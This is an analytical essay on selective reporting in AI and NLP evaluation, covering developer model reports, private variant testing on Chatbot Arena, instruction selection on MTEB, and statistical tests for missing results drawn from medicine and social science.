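For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues read 186 reports that developers had published with their models, including model cards, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They looked for seven subjects, among them bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more thoroughly, but only the developer has authoritative information about its training data, costs and labour.

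Saturation is a poor explanation for these gaps. Stanford HAI reports that 26 leading models had hallucination rates from 22% to 94% on a new accuracy test. It also found that every model tested became less safe when users tried to get around its safeguards. Developers might well prefer not to advertise such results.

Developers would also leave these gaps if they gave reporting low priority, and there is direct evidence that some do. In interviews, developers told Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues that they gave social-impact disclosures less attention unless these helped sell the product or meet a legal requirement. Developers hiding bad results might say the same, but a company that never ran a test has no result to hide. A developer that uses its own safety tests instead of public ones would also leave a table of public benchmarks blank.

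Developers may be justified in deliberately leaving out some safety information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers may withhold example questions from tests of chemical and biological risk because they could reveal dangerous information or leak into later models' training data. These are good reasons to keep the questions private, but they don't by themselves explain a missing score.

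Developers also leave out many results for languages other than English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) examined 23 releases from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 35% reported no multilingual dataset, and 93% of the possible pairings of a model with a multilingual dataset had no reported result. Developers almost never used datasets originally written in African or Indian languages.

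Stanford HAI concludes that AI works best in English, by a wider margin than global benchmarks suggest. On a Slovenian test of common sense, several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of standard Slovenian. Developers may leave out tests in other languages and dialects because they don't know the datasets or have few customers who speak them. If the missing scores would have been low, the published average is too high, whatever the reason for leaving them out.

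## Studies that recovered the unreported results

Researchers have to recover missing scores to find out whether they are worse than published ones. They can do this if the original team left a record of what it planned or ran, or if they can run the missing tests themselves. Medicine has the best records, and they show directly that disappointing results are more likely to go unreported. In NLP, one study recovered the number of hidden tests but not their scores, and another recovered scores that developers could have obtained but may never have seen.

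### Plans written before the results

Before a clinical trial begins, the investigators submit a protocol to an ethics committee, listing the outcomes they intend to measure. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the 122 articles that the trials produced. The study also surveyed the investigators. It identified 3,736 outcomes, about 37 per trial.

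For the average trial, the articles gave too little data for a meta-analysis on 50% of benefit outcomes and 65% of harm outcomes. These figures only count gaps, as the surveys of NLP papers do, but Chan and colleagues could also relate the gaps to the results. Among benefit outcomes, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant results as for the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0). For harm outcomes, they were 4.7 times as high (1.8 to 12.0). At an odds ratio of 2.4, a trial that fully reported half of its non-significant benefit outcomes would fully report about 71% of its significant ones.

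Of the 49 investigators who answered the survey question, 42 denied having any unreported outcomes, although the protocols clearly showed some. Bell and Kampman's proposed survey of machine learning researchers might therefore miss many unreported results. A related study, *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, asked authors why they had left out benefit outcomes. Common reasons were lack of space, clinical importance or statistical significance. The first two would sound innocent in an NLP paper, but the incompletely reported outcomes in that study had about twice the odds of being non-significant.

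In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

This comparison doesn't recover any particular missing result, and publication bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If 44% of all tested hypotheses were successful and journals published every success, they would have to publish only about one in thirty failures for the published success rate to reach 96%. Flexible analysis may instead have turned some failures into successes, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure about. Scheel and colleagues consider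 it plausible that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both contributed to the lower success rate in registered reports.

### Hidden entries on Chatbot Arena

NLP researchers seldom file protocols, so the best-known attempt to uncover hidden results in the field relied on asking the models themselves. Models on Chatbot Arena compete anonymously for visitors' votes, which the leaderboard turns into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate strength from contests between pairs. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a model with score $R_i$ beats one with score $R_j$ with probability

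$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}} .$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6%.

Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names and see their scores privately. The operators remove these contests from the data they publish. To find the private entries anyway, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025, opening each with a question such as "Who are you?" Many anonymous models replied with the name of their maker. The leaderboard discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the rankings.

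"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 64 private models on Chatbot Arena to ten organisations and found 14 more that it could not trace. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard before the release of its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Academic laboratories had none.

The method can misattribute models because their answers about who made them can be wrong. Several answers named OpenAI or Google for models that appeared to belong to the leaderboard's operators, and Singh and colleagues reassigned those models. The three months also coincided with a major release by Meta, so the count may make other companies look more restrained than they usually were.

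Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. Meta had at least 27 chances to pick a high score, and the model it made public entered the leaderboard in second place. But the count doesn't show that this model had scored highest of the 27, or that all 27 were candidates for the same release. Some may have been early drafts or models of different sizes. Later work still uses the number as a reference point. For example, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses it when calculating how much hidden selection a published lead could survive.

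The Llama 4 entry had another problem that did not depend on private tests. In April 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then added the version that the public could download. Until then, the leaderboard had a score only for the customized model, which readers couldn't use.

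### How much private testing raises a score

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. They generated votes for each variant, estimated its score and kept the highest. With twenty variants, the best score was about 50 points above the average, although a summary elsewhere in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points with only ten.

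They also ran two small tests on the real leaderboard with models made by Cohere, one of the companies that compete there. First they entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Then they entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

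Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Each interval extends about 21 points either side of the score, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who published the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average without improving the model.

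The larger dispute was about the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, objects that the original version drew scores from bell curves with an arbitrary spread and did not model votes. The operators ran their own simulation with real leaderboard data and identical models, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A third estimate comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which resampled 4,676 Chatbot Arena contests and found that publishing the best of 27 variants would gain about 46 points with human voters.

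Dividing each gain by the expected maximum in the best-of-$k$ formula gives the spread of scores that the gain implies, which makes these estimates easier to reconcile.

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, detailed account | 20 | about 50 | 27 |
| *Hidden Measurement Error* | 27 | 46 | 23 |
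| Arena | 50 | about 11 | 5 |

A rough calculation shows how much of this spread could be luck. After $n$ votes against equally strong opponents, a model's win rate has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Near a 50% win rate, one leaderboard point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate. If we ignore ties, the score's standard deviation is therefore about 6 points after 3,000 votes, 11 points after 1,000 and 23 points after 230. The operators' estimate is close to what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce the 46-point estimate only if each model had received a few hundred votes.

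At 3,000 votes, a spread of 27 points would have to come mainly from real differences between the variants rather than luck. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that such differences are harmless, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. If twenty variants had a spread of 27 points and luck alone would produce a spread of 6, luck would account for only about 5% of the variance, since variances add. The winner would look 50 points better than the average variant. About 3 of those points would be luck, and the other 47 would be a real advantage with the leaderboard's voters.

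If so, the operators are right that the published score describes the released model fairly well. Singh and colleagues are also right that private testing gives an advantage, because a developer with only one entry must choose a variant without seeing any votes. In their simulation, this advantage let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one. The gain would be misleading evidence about a company's training method or its typical model. It also might not carry over to other tests, since the developer chose the variant for its appeal to these voters.

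The operators' other defence is that voting continues after a model's release. The new votes played no part in selecting the model, so they reduce the effect of lucky earlier votes on its score. If a model had 3,000 votes before release and gets 3,000 more, the part of its score due to luck is roughly halved. This works only if the released model is the one the developer tested. The new votes also provide no information about the variants the developer withdrew.

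The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues believed that only some developers knew they could test many variants. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. A policy open to every developer can still favour large companies, which have more variants to test.

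### What the leaderboard changed

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to stop developers from withdrawing scores, keep the scores of all tested variants visible, and cap the number of variants per developer. The operators did not adopt these proposals. In their first public response, they stressed that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed that they did not address the main complaint, that a developer can pick the highest scorer and quietly retract the others.

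LMArena's earlier rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, let developers test several variants before release, withdraw them and receive the results privately. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows this. The main change for private tests is that if a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, the leaderboard marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

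The operators originally promised this label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and set the requirement at 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule covers any model that its developer tested anonymously, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the same rules. Readers can see that a score is provisional, but not how many other variants the developer tested or how well those did.

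The rules are stricter for public models. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and the leaderboard publishes the score. A developer who presents a model on the site shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the presented and released versions are identical, and the operators remove the model if they differ. These rules would prevent some forms of selective reporting, but a developer can still choose which models to make public while they are anonymous.

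Singh and colleagues also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in contests without any announcement, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models. A retired model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones, even as the mix of prompts changes. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking, even though no developer had hidden a result. The operators have since adopted a proposal to keep a public list of all the models they have retired.

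### Prompts that developers could have used

Outsiders couldn't see the hidden scores on Chatbot Arena, but they can produce missing scores themselves for models that anyone can download. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) did this in *One prompt is not enough* for text-embedding models on tasks from the MTEB benchmark. Many recent embedding models take a short instruction along with the text, such as a request to find passages that answer a question. MTEB runs each model with one instruction per task, which the model's developer can supply.

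Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used three language models to write instructions for each of 11 tasks, which covered search, classification, clustering and judging whether two texts have similar meanings. They checked by hand that the instructions made sense and removed near-duplicates. This left 38 to 45 instructions per task, averaging about eight words each. They then ran six embedding models with every instruction and compared the scores with those reported on MTEB.

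Most of the models tended to have reported scores above the median of this distribution. On MIRACL, a search task, one Qwen model's reported score fell in a small cluster above the main group of results. Other reported scores were too low. On three tasks, including one on tweet sentiment, BGE models had reported scores near the bottom of their distributions, and a few scores were far below the typical range.

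The choice of instruction usually made a modest difference. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was between 2% and 6%, depending on the model, though the coefficient reached 30–45% for a few combinations of BGE model and task. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one BGE model its best instruction on every task and left the other five models unchanged, that model rose from fifth place to third. They could put any of the six first, but only by also giving every rival its worst instruction. A developer can't control rivals' entries on the leaderboard, but someone writing a paper could choose the instructions for every model in it.

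Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting a favourable instruction "prompt hacking", but they stress that it need not be intentional. A developer may try a few instructions while building a model and keep the one that works best. Very little selection could produce the observed pattern. If developers picked instructions at random, half of the reported scores would be above the median. If they kept the better of two, the share would be 75%, and with the best of three it would be 87.5%.

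Other explanations involve no selection on test scores. A developer may have trained the model with a particular instruction, which should then work better than one not used in training. Developers may also write better instructions than a language model does, although Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that human-written and generated instructions gave largely similar results. The very low scores are hard to explain as attempts to look good. More likely, some developers chose a poor instruction, or the benchmark supplied one by default, and no one noticed.

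The experiment therefore shows how a reported score compares with plausible alternatives, but not which alternatives a developer had tried. It also covers only English data and small models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters. Even so, someone who pools MTEB scores can reasonably expect many of them to be somewhat higher than a new user would get with their own instruction, and a few to be much lower.

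### A natural experiment in fluid mechanics

Outside NLP, McGreivy and Hakim looked for missing results by finding a group of papers whose authors should have known that a comparison would be unfavorable. Standard numerical methods already solve the equations of fluid flow accurately, so a new machine learning method is attractive mainly if it is faster.

The first group contained 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method on speed or computing cost. The second was a random sample of 60 articles that used physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that is much slower than standard methods on this kind of problem. McGreivy and Hakim argue that the researchers who wrote the second group of articles knew it was slower. If researchers reported speed regardless of whether the result was favorable, the two groups should have mentioned relative speed about equally often. In the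 first group, 61 of 76 abstracts mentioned it (80%), compared with 5 of 60 in the second (8%). Only 7 of those 60 articles (12%) compared speed anywhere in the text.

The gap between 80% and 8% probably exaggerates the effect, because articles had to compare speed somewhere to enter the first group but not the second. Among articles that made the comparison, similar shares put it in the abstract (61 of 76 in the first group and 5 of 7 in the second), though seven articles are too few to say much. The stronger evidence is that 53 of the 60 articles in the second group never compare their method's speed with the standard method's. To know how unusual that is, one would need the same figure for all articles on other machine learning methods, including those that say nothing about speed.

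Some of these 53 teams may never have timed a standard method because they already knew it would be faster. In that case, the comparison is still missing because of how it would have turned out, but nobody withheld a measured result. Other teams may have been interested mainly in something other than speed, such as whether the technique works at all.

McGreivy and Hakim also recovered some missing comparisons by repeating the tests in ten articles with a stronger standard method than the original authors had used. The standard method beat the machine learning system in seven of the ten. One system reported as 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. Another was still faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of 1,000. The ten articles were mostly highly cited and dealt with fairly simple problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Choosing a weak baseline is a different fault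 from omitting a result, although the two can overlap. Three articles in the wider review reported a stronger baseline in their results or appendix but put the comparison with a weaker one in the abstract.

The literature as a whole is consistent with negative results going unreported. Of the 82 articles that compared speed or cost with a standard method, 76 reported doing better and only four reported doing worse. In a separate random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results. These counts don't show whether failures went unpublished or comparisons were omitted. They also can't be applied to NLP, where shared benchmarks often leave researchers less freedom to choose an easy baseline.

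### What happened when MTEB stopped relying on developers' own numbers

MTEB's leaderboard once collected scores that developers had posted on their own model pages. Its maintainers have since replaced these with a central collection of results, which let them check many self-reported scores. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems they had reproducing those scores.

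The difficulties the maintainers list are technical. Some models need a label such as "query:" before a search request and "passage:" before a document. Some need a different instruction for each type of task, and others have special settings or an extra processing stage. In the maintainers' first runs, the BGE models scored much worse than their developers had reported. Once the maintainers' software could add the right labels, it reproduced the reported performance. An outsider who had stopped after the first attempt might have wrongly concluded that the developers had exaggerated.

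Chung and colleagues don't count the scores they failed to reproduce or say whether the self-reported ones were usually too high, so the change of system doesn't provide an estimate of selective reporting. Central results also aren't necessarily independent, because community members, who can include a model's developer, still submit many of the scores. Each submission must now identify the versions of the model, data and code and include a working implementation, so other people can check it. But Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found inflated scores on MTEB after this change, which suggests that a fully reproducible score can still depend on a favourable instruction.

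The maintainers also wanted to show how many of the benchmark's datasets each model had trained on, since such training gives a model an advantage. At first, the leaderboard's default filter showed only models that had trained on none of them and models whose training data were unknown. Admitting to the use of even one dataset therefore removed a model from the default view, which gave developers a reason to disclose nothing. After users complained, the maintainers replaced the filter with a more detailed display.

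### The comparisons that NLP lacks

NLP has no established counterpart to the study of Danish trials. Shared tasks, which are competitions on a common test set, could provide one. The organisers collect the teams' outputs by a deadline and score them all in the same way, so a record exists whether or not a team likes its result. Researchers could check which entries later appeared in full papers, and whether teams were more likely to write up their wins than their losses. They would have to allow for teams that tested several systems before the deadline and submitted only the best.

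Researchers can also use archived outputs to calculate a missing metric, as Marie and colleagues did when they rescored systems from a 2020 translation competition. To measure selective reporting, researchers would have to do the same for many published papers and check whether the omitted metrics were systematically less favourable than the reported ones.

Liang and colleagues filled most of the gaps in their table by running the models themselves, and those runs are another possible source of evidence. One could use them to test whether each model did worse, relative to the others, on scenarios where it had no earlier published score. The result would be uncertain because prompting differed and there were few earlier scores, but the test would compare reported and unreported results more directly than counting empty cells does.

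NLP also has no established equivalent of psychology's comparison with registered reports. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim were still urging machine learning journals and conferences to accept them. An NLP registered report would name the benchmarks, components, metrics and baselines in advance, and readers could check the final paper against that list. However, a team can run many benchmarks in an afternoon, so it could see its results before writing the plan. Registration would work better if the organisers kept the test data private until they had accepted the plan.

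## Statistical signs of omission across a literature

Most missing results leave no protocol or archive, and re-running old systems is often impractical. But if weak results tend to go missing, the published ones should show traces, such as suspiciously high scores from small tests or more successes than the experiments could plausibly produce. Medical researchers and social scientists have developed tests for such traces. Machine learning researchers were slow to take up this kind of meta-analysis, and Henderson and Brunksill (2018) wrote in *Distilling Information from a Flood* that it had not yet become popular in their field. The tests can suggest that a literature is missing something, but they can't identify the papers responsible, and all of them can give a positive result when nothing is missing.

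### High scores from small test sets

Scores from smaller test sets are less precise. The standard deviation of a single score, calculated earlier as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a true accuracy of $p$ on $n$ questions, is also called its standard error ($SE$). At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for 500 questions and 0.6 for 5,000.

If many teams build equally good classifiers and each tests its own on different data, scores from small test sets will scatter more widely around the true performance than scores from large ones. A funnel plot puts each study's result on the horizontal axis and its statistical precision on the vertical axis, so a complete literature forms a symmetrical funnel that is wide at the bottom. If teams leave disappointing results unpublished, points will be missing from the lower left of the funnel, because results far below the true performance come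 mostly from small studies.

Egger's regression turns this into a calculation. It fits a line through the results $y_i$, giving more weight to the precise ones:

$$y_i = b_0 + b_1\, SE_i .$$

In a complete literature, $b_1$ should be about zero. If every classifier is truly 80% accurate and teams publish only scores above 80%, the earlier threshold formula gives an average excess of 0.80 standard errors. The published average would be 81.4% for test sets of 500 questions and 80.5% for sets of 5,000, and the regression slope $b_1$ would be 0.80. The intercept $b_0$, the predicted score on an infinitely large test set, would be the true 80%.

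In research on detecting dementia from speech, studies with larger samples tend to report lower accuracy. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, collected 77 studies from three reviews and ran a regression on 59 classifiers. Accuracy fell by 4 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of the sample size. If they used the natural logarithm, a tenfold increase in sample size went with a drop of about 9 points. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since more training data should improve a classifier or leave it unchanged.

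They attribute the drop to publication bias and overfitting. A team overfits if, for example, it uses the whole dataset to choose which features of speech to measure before setting part of it aside for testing. This inflates the score even if the team publishes everything, and the effect is largest when the dataset is small.

Their data collection may also have contributed. When a paper reported several models, they recorded only the best. The winner's curse is stronger when scores are noisy, so this rule would create some small-study effect even if no results were missing. They also counted training and test participants together, which makes sample size an imperfect guide to precision.

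Studies of brain scans help separate some of these causes. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* drew samples of different sizes from a single dataset and traced misleadingly high accuracies mainly to small test sets, not small training sets. But a small test set is about as likely to give a misleadingly low score as a high one, so the average rises only if something else, such as publication bias, removes the low scores.

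*Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* includes a funnel plot of classifier studies, which is significantly lopsided. Accuracy also fell as sample size grew, with a correlation of −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first episodes of psychosis, after one outlier was removed. Publication date may explain part of this, since most studies up to 2015 reported accuracies of 70–100%, while later ones ranged from chance level to 85%. If the early studies were also smaller and less careful, the funnel plot would be lopsided even if no results had been omitted.

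Contamination, also called data leakage, is another possible cause. *The Illusion of Detection* (Sha, Qualter and colleagues) re-examined 25 studies that detect mental disorders from audio. It found that leakage, reliance on a single seed and a shortage of large, realistic datasets were recurring problems that probably inflated the results.

A funnel plot can't distinguish overfitting from publication bias, but Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to do so with a more detailed model. They write the average published accuracy at sample size $n$ as

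$$A + \alpha n^{\beta} + \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\,\psi(n) .$$

Here $A$ is the best accuracy the field could reach with unlimited data, and the second term, which is negative, is the shortfall from limited data. The third term is the gain from overfitting, and the fourth is the gain from publishing only scores above a threshold. Overfitting and the publication threshold both raise the average score in this model, but only the threshold changes the spread, which it narrows by cutting off low scores. Saidi and colleagues therefore fit the model to both the average and the spread.

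The method worked well on simulated data. On real studies of brain scans, they compared their estimates of $A$ with large studies published later.

| Condition | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |

The autism result falls 5 points below the interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the later study's model had room for improvement, but their correction may equally have been too small. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true limit.

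The closest thing to a funnel test in mainstream NLP uses human ratings. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) covers 117 comparisons between a new model and its best baseline, taken from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference. The new model's advantage was slightly smaller when people rated more items, but the correlation was weak and not significant (Kendall's τ = −0.07, p = 0.32). This is only weak evidence against publication bias, because 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer and so differed little in size.

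### One test set for everyone

Funnel plots suit fields in which each team collects its own data. Most NLP teams use a shared test set, so the number of questions is the same across their papers. The points then lie at nearly the same height on the plot and don't form a funnel.

The remaining variation in standard error is misleading because it depends on accuracy. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points at 80% accuracy and 0.7 points at 95%. Better systems therefore look more precise even when tested on the same number of questions, which could hide a real small-study effect.

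Plotting margins instead of scores causes the opposite problem. Let $d$ be the share of questions that exactly one of two systems answers correctly, and let $\Delta$ be the difference in their accuracy. The standard error of the margin is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} .$$

When two systems' accuracies differ by 4 points, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 4% of the questions, whereas two nearly identical systems may disagree in this way on very few. Large margins therefore tend to have large standard errors, and Egger's regression could show a small-study effect that comes only from arithmetic. The link between margin and disagreement is strong in practice. Card and colleagues found that a baseline's accuracy and the margin over it explained 97% of the variation in how often two models agreed on GLUE questions.

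Shared questions also make errors correlated. The standard models of meta-analysis, as Haghnejad and Farahati (2024), in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*, set them out, assume that each study's chance error is independent of the others. Suppose 20 papers each report an accuracy of about 80% on the same 1,000 questions. Under that assumption, their average would have a standard error of 0.3 points. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the correct figure is

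$$1.26\sqrt{0.75 + \frac{0.25}{20}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points.}$$

More papers will barely reduce this error, because they can't correct for an unusually easy or hard set of questions.

Comparing different tasks restores some variation in test-set size, since GLUE's test sets range from 147 to 390,965 questions. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how much room for improvement remains. Across the eight GLUE test sets for which Card and colleagues give figures, the rank correlation between size and average claimed gain is −0.33. Omission would produce a negative correlation, but with only eight test sets, this one could easily be due to chance.

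### Scores just above the record

A team that narrowly beats the previous state of the art can make that its headline result, while a team that falls just short may try another seed, switch metrics or give up. If many teams behave this way, the literature should contain more scores just above the old record than just below it.

Social scientists look for this kind of bunching around the threshold for statistical significance with a caliper test, which counts the results in a narrow band on each side. If the threshold doesn't influence what gets published, a result this close to it should be about equally likely to fall on either side. Out of 40 such results, 30 or more would fall above the threshold by chance only about once in 900 tries. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) found about three times as many results just above the threshold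 as just below it in one type of political science study.

*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) explains why the caliper test works. Honest results should have a smooth distribution, with no jump at the threshold. Teams that try again only when their first result falls short create a jump there. Other kinds of selective reporting can leave a distribution that honest reporting could also have produced. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) adds that the caliper test detects only local jumps and that its result depends on the width of the band around the threshold.

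Apparently no one has published a caliper test of benchmark scores around the previous record. Someone could run one by subtracting the record at the time of submission from each paper's score, then counting the small positive and negative margins, but they would need many papers. When *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applied the test with the standard band around the usual significance threshold, only three estimates fell inside it.

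Rounding can also create false bunching. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) found sharp jumps in p-values from engineering and medicine, but the jumps were no longer significant after a correction for rounding. Benchmark scores have a similar problem. On a test set of 147 questions, such as GLUE's WNLI, one more correct answer adds 0.7 points, so a band of half a point on each side of the record would contain only exact ties.

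Even a clear jump would be hard to interpret, because researchers pursuing records would produce one without hiding any results. Suppose a team starts with the record-holding system, makes real improvements of 0.2 points at a time, and writes its paper as soon as it has a new record. Its margin over the old record will be small and positive, even though the team has no failed final system to hide.

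Margins also tend to be small when teams report all their results, because they build on each other's work. On all ten leaderboards that Oh examined, which list losing models as well as winners, the gap between first and second place was less than 2%. But this crowding produces scores both above and below a record, while teams that stop once they beat the record produce only scores above it.

A new test set could help separate luck from real progress. If teams beat the record by trying many random seeds, their leads should shrink on new questions. Real improvements should persist on average, even if the teams were trying to beat the record when they made them.

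### More successes than the experiments could produce

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a true effect as significant. Suppose 20 studies each had 50% power. The probability that all 20 would reach significance is

$$0.5^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. If a literature contained 20 such studies and no failures, a reader could reasonably suspect that other studies had gone missing or that some failures had become successes during analysis. Outside this extreme case, one adds up the studies' power to get the expected number of successes and compares that with the number observed.

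Card and colleagues estimated statistical power for GLUE in 2020, so their figures describe old systems. They took 57 claimed improvements from 14 papers and estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that a study could detect with 80% power, the usual standard.

| GLUE test set | Questions | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
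| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the claims had adequate statistical power and that about 51% would have been significant if tested. Most of the papers reported no significance test.

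Only about half of the claims would have been significant, so these figures don't show an excess of significant results. Authors usually counted a higher score as a success, which is a much easier standard. The next table compares the two standards for 20 independent studies. It gives the true gain in standard errors and uses a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True gain | Chance of a significant win | All 20 significant | Chance of a higher score | All 20 higher |
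|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | Practically zero | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 17% | Practically zero | 84% | 3% |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1 in a million | 97.5% | 60% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1% | 99.7% | 95% |

If each of 20 studies has 50% power, it would be extraordinary for all 20 to find a significant gain, but more likely than not that all 20 would find a higher score. An unbroken run of bolded top scores is therefore suspicious only if there is reason to think the true gains are very small.

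Complete leaderboards give a rough idea of how often a comparison should be significant when nobody selects the results. Oh compared leading models across all the tasks on each leaderboard with a standard significance test. The difference was significant for 75% of pairs on HELM MMLU, 49% on LiveBench and 9% on a speech recognition leaderboard with only eight datasets. If every paper that compared two leading models on LiveBench reported a significant difference, some results would probably be missing.

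According to Oh, the share of abstracts at major AI conferences that mention the state of the art often exceeds 30%. On the ten leaderboards, between 39% and 75% of pairs of leading models failed at least one of three checks on the size of the lead, its consistency across tasks and its dependence on a few of them. Many claims of a new record may therefore be stronger than the evidence supports. But the number of such claims doesn't show that anyone omitted a result, since new records may be common in a fast-moving field and some abstracts may mention the state of the art without claiming to beat it.

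A shared baseline is one of several other reasons why a literature might contain too many successes. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the 20 studies are independent, but in NLP all 20 may compare their systems with the same published score. If the baseline and the 20 new systems are equally good, all 20 will beat the baseline whenever it has the lowest of the 21 scores. The probability of that is 1 in 21, or nearly 5%.

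Teams also screen their ideas before they use the test set. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Card and colleagues found that the difference between two models' development scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the difference between their test scores. The correlation would be lower among models of similar quality. Even so, a team that drops ideas after poor development scores will win most of its test comparisons. Its failed ideas remain unpublished, but the gains it publishes may be largely real.

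Weak baselines can also have a large effect. Henderson and Brunksill point out that researchers have an incentive to find conditions in which the baseline does badly. In the fluid-mechanics literature described earlier, nearly every article that compared its method with a standard one claimed to beat it. This looks like a clear case of excess success, but 79% of the winning claims relied on weak baselines, according to the summary of that review in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026).

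Selective reporting contributed too. McGreivy and Hakim read the articles closely and found six that gave running times for some equations but not others, and two that highlighted only the most successful equation. Nine articles measured performance in non-standard ways that made the method look better or concealed a negative result. McGreivy and Hakim could not have distinguished these articles from those that only used a weak baseline by counting successes.

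### A free choice of metrics

Authors can also produce too many significant results by leaving out metrics, even when no study is missing. In *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) compared two programs that label each word's part of speech. On ordinary accuracy, the programs differed significantly on three of ten datasets, and one of those three favoured the program that was slightly worse on average.

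They then let themselves choose among three metrics: ordinary accuracy, accuracy on words absent from the training data, and accuracy over whole sentences. By their count, the difference was now significant on nine of the ten datasets, although the p-values they report support only eight. Testing only sentences below a favourable length raised the number of significant differences from four to eight. In both cases, an author could publish a correct p-value with no obvious sign that other results had been left out.

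A simulation by Søgaard and colleagues shows how choosing among metrics and data splits creates false positives. They repeatedly drew two samples from the same distribution, so any significant difference was due to chance. With one metric, 4.8% of comparisons were significant at the 5% level. The share rose to 10.0% when they could choose between that metric and a slightly distorted copy, and to 16.2% when they could choose between two independent metrics and between two random halves of the data.

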